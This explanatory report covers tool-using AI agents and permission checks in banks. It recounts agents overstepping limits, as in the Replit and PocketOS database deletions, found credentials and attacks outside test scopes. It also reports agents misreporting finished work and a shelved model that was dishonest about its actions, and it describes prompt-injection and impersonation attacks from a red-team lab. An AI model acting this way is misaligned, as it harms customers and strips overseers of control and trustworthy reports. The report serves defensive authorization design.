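# AI agents that act through tools, and permission checks before they act in regulated institutions

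## How an AI agent acts through tools, and what permission means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal and a set of tools, choosing each step based on what it has read so far. The tools are software functions that might, for example, look up an account or post a payment. Like a chatbot without tools, an agent produces text, but other software picks out part of that text and carries it out, so the output can move money or change a record without a person first reading it and deciding what to do.

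Conventional programs have moved money for decades, but an AI agent's program does not fix the next step in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, contrasts agents with service accounts, such as the one under which a bank's overnight payment job runs. The job executes a stable program against known resources, whereas an agent chooses among its tools while it runs, and the results from earlier tools can change what it does next. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on something instead of only looking it up. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article by Ruppert from FINRA, the regulator of US brokerage firms, reports that agents at these firms have moved from talk to early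 practical use. Firms are exploring agents ranging from conversational ones to ones that execute trades.

### A bank's customer-service agent

Suppose a bank puts an agent behind the chat window on its website and gives it three tools:

- `read_record` returns a customer's details, balance and recent transactions.
- `issue_refund` credits an amount to an account.
- `send_message` emails a text to an address.

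The bank has also set limits. The agent may read the record of the one customer it is talking to, refund them up to $100, and write to them. The bank is the agent's *principal*, the person or institution on whose behalf it acts. Customers also give the agent instructions, but asking for more than the bank allows does not change the limits.

This agent is realistic but small. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists account look-ups and refunds among the things a model might do through tools. Researchers already test agents that can do far more. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) simulate a bank where the agent has 17 tools, including ones for changing PINs and making transfers, and 698 internal policy documents to search. In *Bank-World* (2026), another simulated bank, agents post transactions and update records. They often have to combine facts from several systems, because a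 balance alone does not establish whether a customer's funds are available for a given use.

### One turn of the loop

A customer writes that the bank has charged her the same $80 fee twice. The software around the model, which the bank's developers control, combines the bank's standing instructions, a description of the three tools, and the customer's message into the *context*, which is all the text the model will read. The $100 limit is one more sentence in that text.

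The model begins by requesting the customer's record. The software fetches the record and adds it to the context, where the fee does appear twice. The model then writes a second *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given values. Following the general form in OpenAI's guide, the call has a name, a set of arguments and an identifier that later ties the result to the request:

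```
{
  "call_id": "call_017",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "30418852",
    "amount": 80.00,
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason": "duplicate fee"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The bank's software reads the tool's name and arguments and runs the bank's refund function. That function contacts the payments system and presents a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that makes a system accept a request. The credential stays in the bank's software. The model doesn't need a copy, because it receives only the tool's description and result, not the code.

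The payments system accepts the key, credits $80 and returns a confirmation. The software adds the confirmation to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. The model may now call `send_message` to confirm the refund by email, or answer in the chat. The loop normally ends when the model replies without calling another tool.

Developers do not have to write this loop themselves. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* points them to a ready-made "tool runner" that executes the tools and sends the results back automatically. Unless developers add a check, the loop carries out the request with no step that decides whether the refund should happen. OpenAI offers a strict mode that requires the arguments to match the declared format, so an amount has to be a number, but a refund of 8,000 passes whether or not it is allowed. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* make the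 same point, that a valid request can still be forbidden. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents execute, distinguishes the syntax of a call, which the usual protocols secure, from its authorization, which they leave out.

### Ability, credential, authority and law

"The agent can issue refunds" may mean that the tool exists, that the payments system will accept the request, that the bank has agreed to it, or that the law permits it. Some of these can be true while others are false.

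*Ability* is what the tools do when the model calls them. The bank's `send_message` accepts any address, and `read_record` accepts any customer number. Developers can limit this ability when they design the tools. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in values that the software already holds. The bank could follow this advice by having its own code supply the logged-in customer's account number, so that the model could not enter someone else's.

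The *credential* determines which requests other systems will accept, and these often go far beyond what the job needs. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, and express the limits as short labels. Surapani and colleagues point out that a label such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task. A mail system that receives a valid key with that label will deliver to anyone. AWS's developer guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, warns that if the software fails to pass the user's identity along with each call, every call runs with the agent's own permissions. At the bank, the records system would then receive the same key whichever customer was in the chat, and would return any record the agent requested.

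*Authority* is the range of actions that the principal has given the agent the right to take. In the example, it consists of the bank's three limits. A credential can fail to preserve the limits on an agent's authority even when everyone does their part correctly. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a user who permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records that permission accurately, then issues a credential that covers sending any mail. If the mail service has no other information, it can correctly validate the credential and deliver to Bob.

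Law and house rules limit the bank itself, and so limit what it can pass on to an agent.

An agent can have the ability and the credential to take an action that is neither authorised nor lawful. The customer's $80 fee was for a returned rent payment, and her record contains her landlord's email address. To clear up the missed rent, the agent emails the landlord a list of her recent transactions, which she has not asked it to do. The tool takes the address, the mail system accepts the key, and the message goes out. But the bank authorised messages only to the customer. *Limits on disclosure of nonpublic personal information to nonaffiliated third parties*, a privacy rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer finance, also bars a bank from disclosing a consumer's nonpublic information to an unaffiliated third party unless it has first given notice and a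 reasonable chance to opt out, or another exception applies. If no exception applies and the bank has never given notice of any sharing with landlords, the email would break this rule. The rule was not written with agents in mind, so applying it here is an inference, but a short one, because the duty falls on the bank and the section does not distinguish between an email from a clerk and an email from software.

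Whether an agent has authority to do something is also separate from whether the law allows it. If the bank had wrongly charged $140, refunding it would be legal, and the bank might well owe the money, but the refund would exceed the agent's authority. If a manager instructed the agent to send tenants' statements to their landlords, the agent would have its principal's permission, but the disclosures could still be unlawful.

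The UT Austin slides recount a case from July 2025 that shows the first of these gaps outside banking. A user of Replit, a service for building software with AI, had repeatedly told its agent to respect a code freeze, which meant changing nothing. This instruction withdrew the agent's authority to make changes, but its credential for the live database still worked. The agent ran a destructive command and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, though a restore later worked.

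### Why a wrong action matters more in a regulated institution

A regulated institution here means one that must be able to show a supervisor that it authorised its actions and that they were lawful, such as a bank, broker or hospital. The US standards for banks in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) call for clear lines of authority, adequate procedures to safeguard assets, and controls that provide for compliance with the law. For hospitals, the federal rule on electronic health information, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, allows access only to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights, which plainly includes a hospital's agent. It also requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that hold this information. For brokers, Ruppert notes that FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral and that they continue to apply when a firm uses generative AI.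 Ruppert also lists the risk that agents may act beyond the user's actual or intended authority.

For such an institution, a wrong action is harder to catch than a wrong answer. If a chatbot tells the customer that she is due $800 when she is due $80, somebody still has to pay it and may notice the error. If the agent calls `issue_refund` with 800, the money goes straight into her account. Pai and Xian observe that a single unsafe call can cause a loss even when the agent's closing message sounds cautious, so reading the conversation afterwards is a poor guide to what happened. In their tests, four agents safely handled between 49% and 65% of 107 fraud scenarios. The tests were preliminary, with one trial per scenario, and the scenarios were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't measure the failure rate with ordinary customers.

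Some actions are also hard to undo. A bank can often reverse a mistaken credit, but it cannot recall the email to the landlord. Cancelling the agent's access afterwards does not retrieve the email either. Zhou and Zhang note that this limit applies to any information that has already reached its recipient.

An agent can reach the right outcome through a step it had no permission to take. Suppose that before refunding the $80, the agent opens another customer's record to see how the bank dealt with a similar complaint. The refund is correct, but the agent had no right to read that record, and a test that scores only the outcome would still pass it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that where compliance matters, the question is whether each step was authorised and whether the institution can reconstruct the sequence. A supervisor looking into the second customer's complaint would presumably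 want to know both.

### Where a permission check would sit

This report examines the claim that these agents need a *permission check*, a decision made outside the model about whether to allow a tool call before it runs. Uchibeke (2026) writes in *Before the Tool Call* that "AI agents today have passwords but no permission slips." In the agent's loop, the check goes between the tool call and the function that holds the credential.

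```
goal and context
  -> model
  -> tool call
  -> [ PERMISSION CHECK ]
  -> function runs with the stored credential
  -> result returns to the context, and the loop repeats
```

There is a decent argument for that exact spot, because earlier there is no definite action to judge, and later the payments system has received a valid key and credits the account. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, stress that the final action, including its amount and recipient, may differ materially from the request or plan that led to it. They use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which software can refuse an action before it has an outside effect. The bank can hold a call there only if the call passes through the bank's own software, as calls to all three tools in the example do. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers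 instead, and Anthropic explains that these have usually already run by the time the customer's software receives the response.

The claim deserves a close look because companies that sell such checks support it. Uchibeke's company sells them, and so does AWS, which tells developers to authorise every tool call outside the model because instructions in a prompt can be manipulated, including by prompt injection (text in an email or web page that the model treats as an instruction though no principal gave it). But Surapani and colleagues take much the same position in a review of the literature. They treat the model's decision to call a tool as only a proposal, which the surrounding system must allow or refuse.

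In the bank example, a check would compare each call with the bank's limits. It would reject the email to the landlord, because the address is not the customer's, and allow the $80 refund. Uchibeke's sample refund policy works this way. It compares the amount with a maximum, and the currency and reason code with lists of permitted values. If the bank had charged the fee only once and the model had misread the record, the call would be the same and the policy would still allow it.

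## What goes wrong when a language model has tools and a goal

The simplest way for an agent to do something its principal never authorised is to misread a record. An agent may also take an unauthorised step to reach its goal, follow instructions that a stranger has planted in something it reads, or let a user talk it into the action. These failures often combine, and none of them requires broken software.

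Several of the cases below come from an experiment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents in a live laboratory. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own isolated virtual machine, with storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Their tools were unrestricted, so the agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite the files that held their own operating instructions. Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Most of the attacks came from non-owners, who had no authority over the agent they were attacking.

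The researchers wrote up eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five attacks that did not work. They wanted to show that such failures happen, and did not estimate how often. A bank is unlikely to give its agent this much freedom, so the cases are better evidence of how agents can fail than of what would happen at a bank.

### Misjudging the situation

A model acts on its context, which is always incomplete. When a fact is missing, the model may act on a likely guess, and the resulting tool call looks the same as one based on a fact it had looked up. Suppose the bank lets its agent fill in the customer number, and the customer mentioned her husband's account earlier in the chat. If the model uses his number by mistake, `read_record` returns his record, and the agent has read something outside its authority, though no one intended it to.

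In one of the laboratory cases, a non-owner gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. After the non-owner confirmed twice, Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had wiped only the local setup. The owner could still see the email on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's mail by hand. Ash had misjudged what the reset would do and had asked the wrong person for consent, since the account belonged to the owner.

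Another agent, Flux, mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

A permission check could catch the husband's customer number by comparing it with the logged-in customer's number. But it would miss a mistake that keeps the call within the limits, such as the misread $80 fee.

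### Taking steps that nobody sanctioned

An agent with a goal is given a result to achieve and left to choose most of the steps. Developers also train models to be resourceful. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model it released in September, OpenAI explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies. This training makes agents useful, but it probably also makes them more likely to look for a way around an obstacle that their principal deliberately put in place.

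Suppose a customer at the bank is owed $140, and the notes in her record contain a code that supervisors use to approve refunds above $100. The agent's goal is to settle her complaint. If the agent copies the code into the refund request, the payments system may accept the request, even though nobody gave the agent a supervisor's authority.

More serious versions of this happened to AI companies during their own tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents breached internal systems and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. Axios also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, including attempts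 to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the prompts in the recent incidents asked the systems only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of them still attacked real targets outside the test. Such an evaluation encourages a model to break into systems, which a bank's refund desk doesn't, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would take actions nobody requested.

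### The PocketOS deletion

A case from ordinary business is closer to the bank's situation. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the data, replied in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS ran the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

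Crane gives intervals more often than clock times. The AI Incident Database's page *Jer Crane* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon, 24 April | The agent is doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It runs into a credential mismatch. |
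| Next | It looks for another credential and finds a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. With this token it sends a single request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. |
| Nine seconds | The deletion takes this long. The volume held the live customer data, and the backups stored with it disappear from view too. |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, who replies that this should not be possible. |
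| Saturday morning | Renters arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them. PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spends the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data. |
| Monday, 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered it. |

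The agent used a credential it had come across, for a purpose nobody had given it, and misjudged what the deletion would affect. Nobody had attacked or manipulated it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

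The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, which forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and the agent had not used it to delete the volume, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and complains that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage. Crane says Railway had no narrower kind, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious and steered people towards too much access.

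Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works. Crane wanted a token limited to a kind of operation, which Abdelwahab describes only in a separate system for third-party apps. A token confined to staging would have prevented the data loss, but presumably not one confined to the live project, where a company also has domains to manage.

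Either way, the login worked, and Abdelwahab writes that "our API honored" the request. An API is an interface through which programs send requests. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent had used an older API that had no such delay. It had sent the request from the command line, so a permission check that covered only a list of named tools could also have missed it. The bank's agent has three tools and no command line, which removes much of this danger.

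### Following planted instructions

Prompt injection is a new form of a problem that Norm Hardy called "the confused deputy" in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the file of billing records in that same directory. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the records, even though the user had no right to change them.

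A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate power at the direction of someone who lacks that power. In Hardy's case, the compiler served both the operator and the user, and could not indicate whose authority it was using for a given write.

The bank's agent is in the same position. It can send email because the bank gave it that power, and it reads text from people who don't have that power. For instance, someone who pays money into the customer's account can often attach a short reference, which then appears among her recent transactions. If a stranger writes instructions to the agent in that field, `read_record` puts them in the model's context alongside the bank's own instructions. If the model follows them and emails the customer's details elsewhere, the request to the mail system will carry the bank's valid key.

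Hardy's compiler was at least predictable, since it wrote to whatever file the user named. An agent's model has to work out from the text itself which parts are instructions and who gave them. Developers train models to prioritize the principal's instructions over text that arrives through a tool, but the training produces only a tendency, which can fail on phrasing nobody tested.

The laboratory agents failed in this way over several days. A non-owner suggested to Ash that they write rules together for running the chat server. Ash saved a link to the rules document in its memory file, and the non-owner could still edit the document. Whenever the non-owner added a rule and reminded Ash to consult the document, Ash tended to comply. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also passed the link to other agents without being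 prompted. Because the link was in Ash's memory file, the planted text remained available to Ash after the original conversation ended.

Shapira and colleagues describe a series of other injections that failed. An attacker disguised instructions as system messages, put them in an image or encoded them. The agent decoded the hidden text, identified it as an attack and refused, and it kept refusing through more than 14 variations of one approach. The attack that worked had relied on a document the agent helped write, which may have made the later additions look legitimate, but one success and one failure are too little evidence to show this.

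### Being talked into it

A customer's messages, unlike a payment reference, are supposed to influence the agent. If she asks for a refund, the agent ought to consider it, but she cannot raise the limit to $140. The model therefore has to follow her requests within the bank's limits and refuse anything beyond them, even if she argues, pleads or claims to be someone else.

The laboratory agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful. One non-owner acted as if a request was urgent and got Ash to provide a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. In a separate test, an agent refused to give out the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The refusal had depended on how the requester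 described the information. A bank's agent could likewise refuse to reveal an account number and then forward a statement that shows it.

Impersonating the owner also worked, but not always. When a non-owner used the owner's name in a channel where Ash had already dealt with both of them, Ash detected that the account was different and refused. In a new private conversation, without that history, Ash accepted the impostor as the owner. The impostor then got Ash to delete its own memory and configuration files and give someone else administrative access.

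The case most like a complaints desk involved a real grievance. Ash had published six researchers' names without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as too little, and Ash kept conceding more. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users, but refused to erase its memory file entirely. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. A customer whom the bank has wrongly charged also has a real grievance, and an agent that keeps improving its offer until she is satisfied could end up offering well over $100.

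A bank's login would have blocked the impersonation, or at least made it much harder, but it would not have helped with the grievance, because that person was who they claimed to be.

### How often it happens

Incident reports don't show how often agents fail. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, but nobody posts about an agent that deletes the right test volume, so nobody knows how many successful actions there are for each failure. The count of failures is also incomplete, because a company may not notice an unauthorised step that did no harm, or may prefer not to publicise one that did. Crane lists several other cases of Cursor's agent destroying files, and firms that sell controls for agents have a commercial interest in compiling such lists. The lists are useful for finding cases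 to investigate.

Tests can measure how often attacks succeed. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the share of indirect prompt injections (those planted in third-party content) that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The model also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with an automated attacker and trained the model with the same general approach, so a human attacker with a new idea might succeed more often.

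Tests of how often models take unsanctioned steps have produced conflicting results. OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. But GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of the AI Security Institute's own simulations, for instance by pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The institute found more unsanctioned activity with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's result.

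The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters for harmful cyber activity to measure what the model would attempt, so users of the finished product should see less of this behaviour. Even so, the gap between 0% and 29.2% is hard to put down to chance. It more likely arose because the two tests put the model in different situations. In a note added to its system card six days after publication, OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of its results.

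OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, which are closer to everyday work. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but the newer model is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. All these figures date from September. OpenAI published a *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for later models in November.

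A newer model can behave worse than its predecessors. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but behaved worse in other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

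OpenAI caught this before release, which counts in favour of testing. For a bank, though, the decision means that replacing a model with a more capable successor can make unauthorised actions more likely. The two faults also make each other worse, because if an agent exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, the bank cannot rely on the agent's summary to discover the breach. Several of the laboratory agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

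### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

A success rate of 99.79% against injection sounds close to safe, and for a single attack it is. But an attacker can try again at almost no cost. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0021)^1000 ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a text that has already failed will probably achieve less than this, and an attacker who learns from each failure may achieve more.

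Ordinary mistakes multiply too, because every copy of an agent runs on the same model and instructions. A clerk who misunderstands a fee affects only the customers that clerk serves. Suppose the bank's agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and on Friday evening the bank renames an $80 fee, and the model mistakes it for a duplicate. If one conversation in a hundred concerns this fee, the agent makes 200 wrong refunds a day. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has made 500 and paid out $40,000. Each refund is under $100 and goes to the right customer, so a check that evaluates each call separately would allow them all.

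The faster an agent acts, the more it can do before anyone can step in. Nobody could have interrupted a nine-second deletion. In another of the laboratory cases, an impostor told Ash about an invented emergency, and Ash emailed an accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list. Recipients were asking about it within minutes, but it was already too late to withdraw the accusation.

The loss then depends on how much of the damage someone can undo. The expected loss is roughly the number of actions, times the share that go wrong, times the average loss from each that remains after any recovery. The bank could probably get back part of the $40,000, but none of 500 statements emailed to the wrong addresses.

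Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion addressed the last part of that formula. The company extended the 48-hour delay to its API, so a customer can now undo a wrong deletion, but this did not make agents any less likely to request one. Before that, recovery depended on disaster backups that Railway kept elsewhere and Crane apparently did not know about. Another Railway customer, who had accidentally erased a live database with a command inside the database, later asked for the same kind of rescue in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

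## The gap between what was asked and what is carried out

Railway's systems deleted the PocketOS data because the token was valid. Nothing in the deletion request showed what Crane had asked the agent to do. An agent turns a person's instruction into a plan and the plan into a tool call, which other software then carries out. The action can depart from what the person wanted at any of these steps, even when the credential is valid.

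*Intent* here means what a principal asked for and would recognise as asked for. The definition includes recognition because people leave details out of their requests. A customer who wants a duplicate fee back doesn't add that the money should go to the account it came from, but she would notice if it went elsewhere. The model's stated reasons are not part of intent. The PocketOS agent wrote a fluent explanation of its deletion, but that doesn't show whether Crane had asked for the deletion. In the bank example, both the bank, as principal, and the customer should be able to recognise the refund as what was asked for.

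### From request to plan, call and effect

In the earlier example of the duplicate $80 fee, the customer asks the bank to correct the mistake, and the agent has to decide what that involves. Suppose it responds to her annoyance by planning to refund both charges, which departs from her request because she owed one of them. It calls `issue_refund` twice, for $80 each time. Neither call exceeds $100, and the payments system accepts the key both times.

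Even with the right plan, the model has to fill in exact values. Suppose the customer has a personal account and a joint account with her brother, and the bank charged the fees to the joint one. The model copies the wrong account number from her record, so the $80 goes to her personal account. A check that the account belongs to this customer would pass. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a worse slip. During routine maintenance, Claude wrote the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` stands for the user's home directory, and the command deleted everything in it.

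A correct call can also have the wrong effect, because other systems determine what the values in it refer to. Suppose the agent emails a confirmation to the address on the customer's record, and that address forwards to everyone in her household. The plan and the call are both what the bank wanted, but the rest of her household now knows about her returned rent payment.

The bank's credential stays valid in all of these cases.

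### Outside agents in customers' accounts

Banks face a harder version of this problem when the agent belongs to someone else. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 22 October, that large US banks were finding outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts. The customer, who is the principal in this case, had generally given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the customer had not asked for. Many banks could not tell whether the customer was directing an agent's activity, and one executive said the bank struggled even to tell agents apart.

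The evidence for these events is thin. Mills relies on unnamed sources, who said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". These statements could both be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution, and an agent that a customer has let in is not obviously rogue. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report.

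On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said on the record that the bank blocks some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money. According to EconoTimes, the bank's executives also warned customers that they could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something they didn't want.

Even without the unnamed sources, it is believable that banks struggle to tell who directed an action. Speakers at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their fraud and identity defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials. Suppose a customer tells her agent to keep enough in her current account for the rent, and the bank receives an instruction to move $3,000 from her savings. She may have asked for exactly that, the agent may have planned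 a larger transfer than she would have wanted, or it may have planned to move $300 and added a zero. The bank receives the same login and instruction in every case, and the conversation that would show which one happened is on another company's servers. Read-only access would prevent the transfer, but it would not help the bank interpret the transfers it does allow.

### A deletion that reached beyond its target

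In September 2026, a coding agent's clean-up script deleted about 48,000 files that the user had wanted to keep, according to one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is based on that post. Nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss when Antipov (2026) described the case in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

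InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option data. The developer had told the agent, Claude Code, to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror.

An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which in Windows look like folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live files, and the new script followed them and deleted what it found there. Antipov reports that the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. According to the developer, the other 48,218 were live.

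The deletion also damaged the local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents to restore them, as InternetUA explains, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that many developers on Reddit blamed the missing remote backup. A backup would have reduced the loss, but the deletion would still have gone against the request.

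The request was clear, and deleting an old copy before making a new one was a reasonable plan. The agent's script could be blamed, since a better one would have removed the junctions without following them, but its apparent target matched the plan, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Even a check on each deletion could have missed it if the check used only path names, because a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's own folder.

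A check therefore has to identify what a name refers to before it can allow or refuse an action. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ZTAC, that identifies the object behind a name, makes its decision about that object, and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same one. This is feasible for files on the developer's own disk. It is harder for the customer's shared email address, because another company's mail server, which the bank can't inspect, may forward the messages.

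### Binding consent to an exact action

One way to narrow the gap is to ask for consent to an exact action instead of a goal, and then run only that action. UT Austin's slides contrast this with a program that gives an agent live credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent works out whose grades to change, and to what, while already making changes.

At the bank, the prepared refund might look like this:

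```
{
  "operation": "issue_refund",
  "account": "30418852",
  "amount": 80.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "fee_entry": "F-2207",
  "preconditions": {
    "fee_entry_is_duplicate": true,
    "already_refunded": false
  }
}
```

Suppose the bank wants the customer to confirm each refund. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The agent proposes the refund, and the bank's software writes it out in full without running it.
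2. The software calculates a *digest*, a short string derived from the text. Changing one digit of the amount would produce a different digest.
3. The customer reads the proposed refund and agrees to it. The software stores her identity, the digest, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once. In UT Austin's example, the approval expires after 15 minutes.
4. Just before execution, the software calculates the digest again and looks up the preconditions again.
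5. The refund runs, and the software records what actually changed.

If the model has swapped the account number in the meantime, the digests differ and the refund does not run. If a fault submits the approved refund twice, the software rejects the second because it has already accepted that random number. The process should also fail closed; UT Austin's slides warn against treating an unavailable approver as permission. The bank's own limits still apply, whatever the customer agrees to.

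A digest protects only what the text contains. If the developer had approved the deletion script, the digest would have matched, because the same script would have run. A list of the files to be deleted would have been more useful, because someone who expected to lose a few thousand files might have stopped at 55,550, if they had read it.

Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an "effect contract", a description of the resources it can access, the data it can send and to whom, and what it can change. The permission check would compare these effects with the policy. It can miss an unauthorised action if the description omits an effect, or block permitted work if the description includes effects that the tool cannot produce. Somebody also has to update the description when the tool's effects change. The bank's mail tool, for example, could start sending a copy of each message to an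 outside analytics company while its name and arguments stayed the same.

### Dynamic linking and signed mandates

European payment law already ties a customer's approval of an online payment to one amount and one payee. The second Payment Services Directive of 2015 and the technical standards published in 2018 require banks to use this *dynamic linking* when they authenticate online payments, with some exceptions. The customer sees both details, and her approval generates a code that is valid only for them. If malicious software changes the payee afterwards, the code no longer matches and the payment fails.

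The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, and the European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the link to amount and payee. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament must still approve the regulation, and the existing rules continue until the new ones apply.

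Dynamic linking would address part of the problem that the US banks reportedly have. An agent with a customer's password could log in, but she would have to approve the amount and payee of any transfer, unless she had also given the agent control of the device she uses to approve payments. The bank could then establish that someone using her device had agreed to move $3,000, but not whether the agent had told her the truth about what the money was for.

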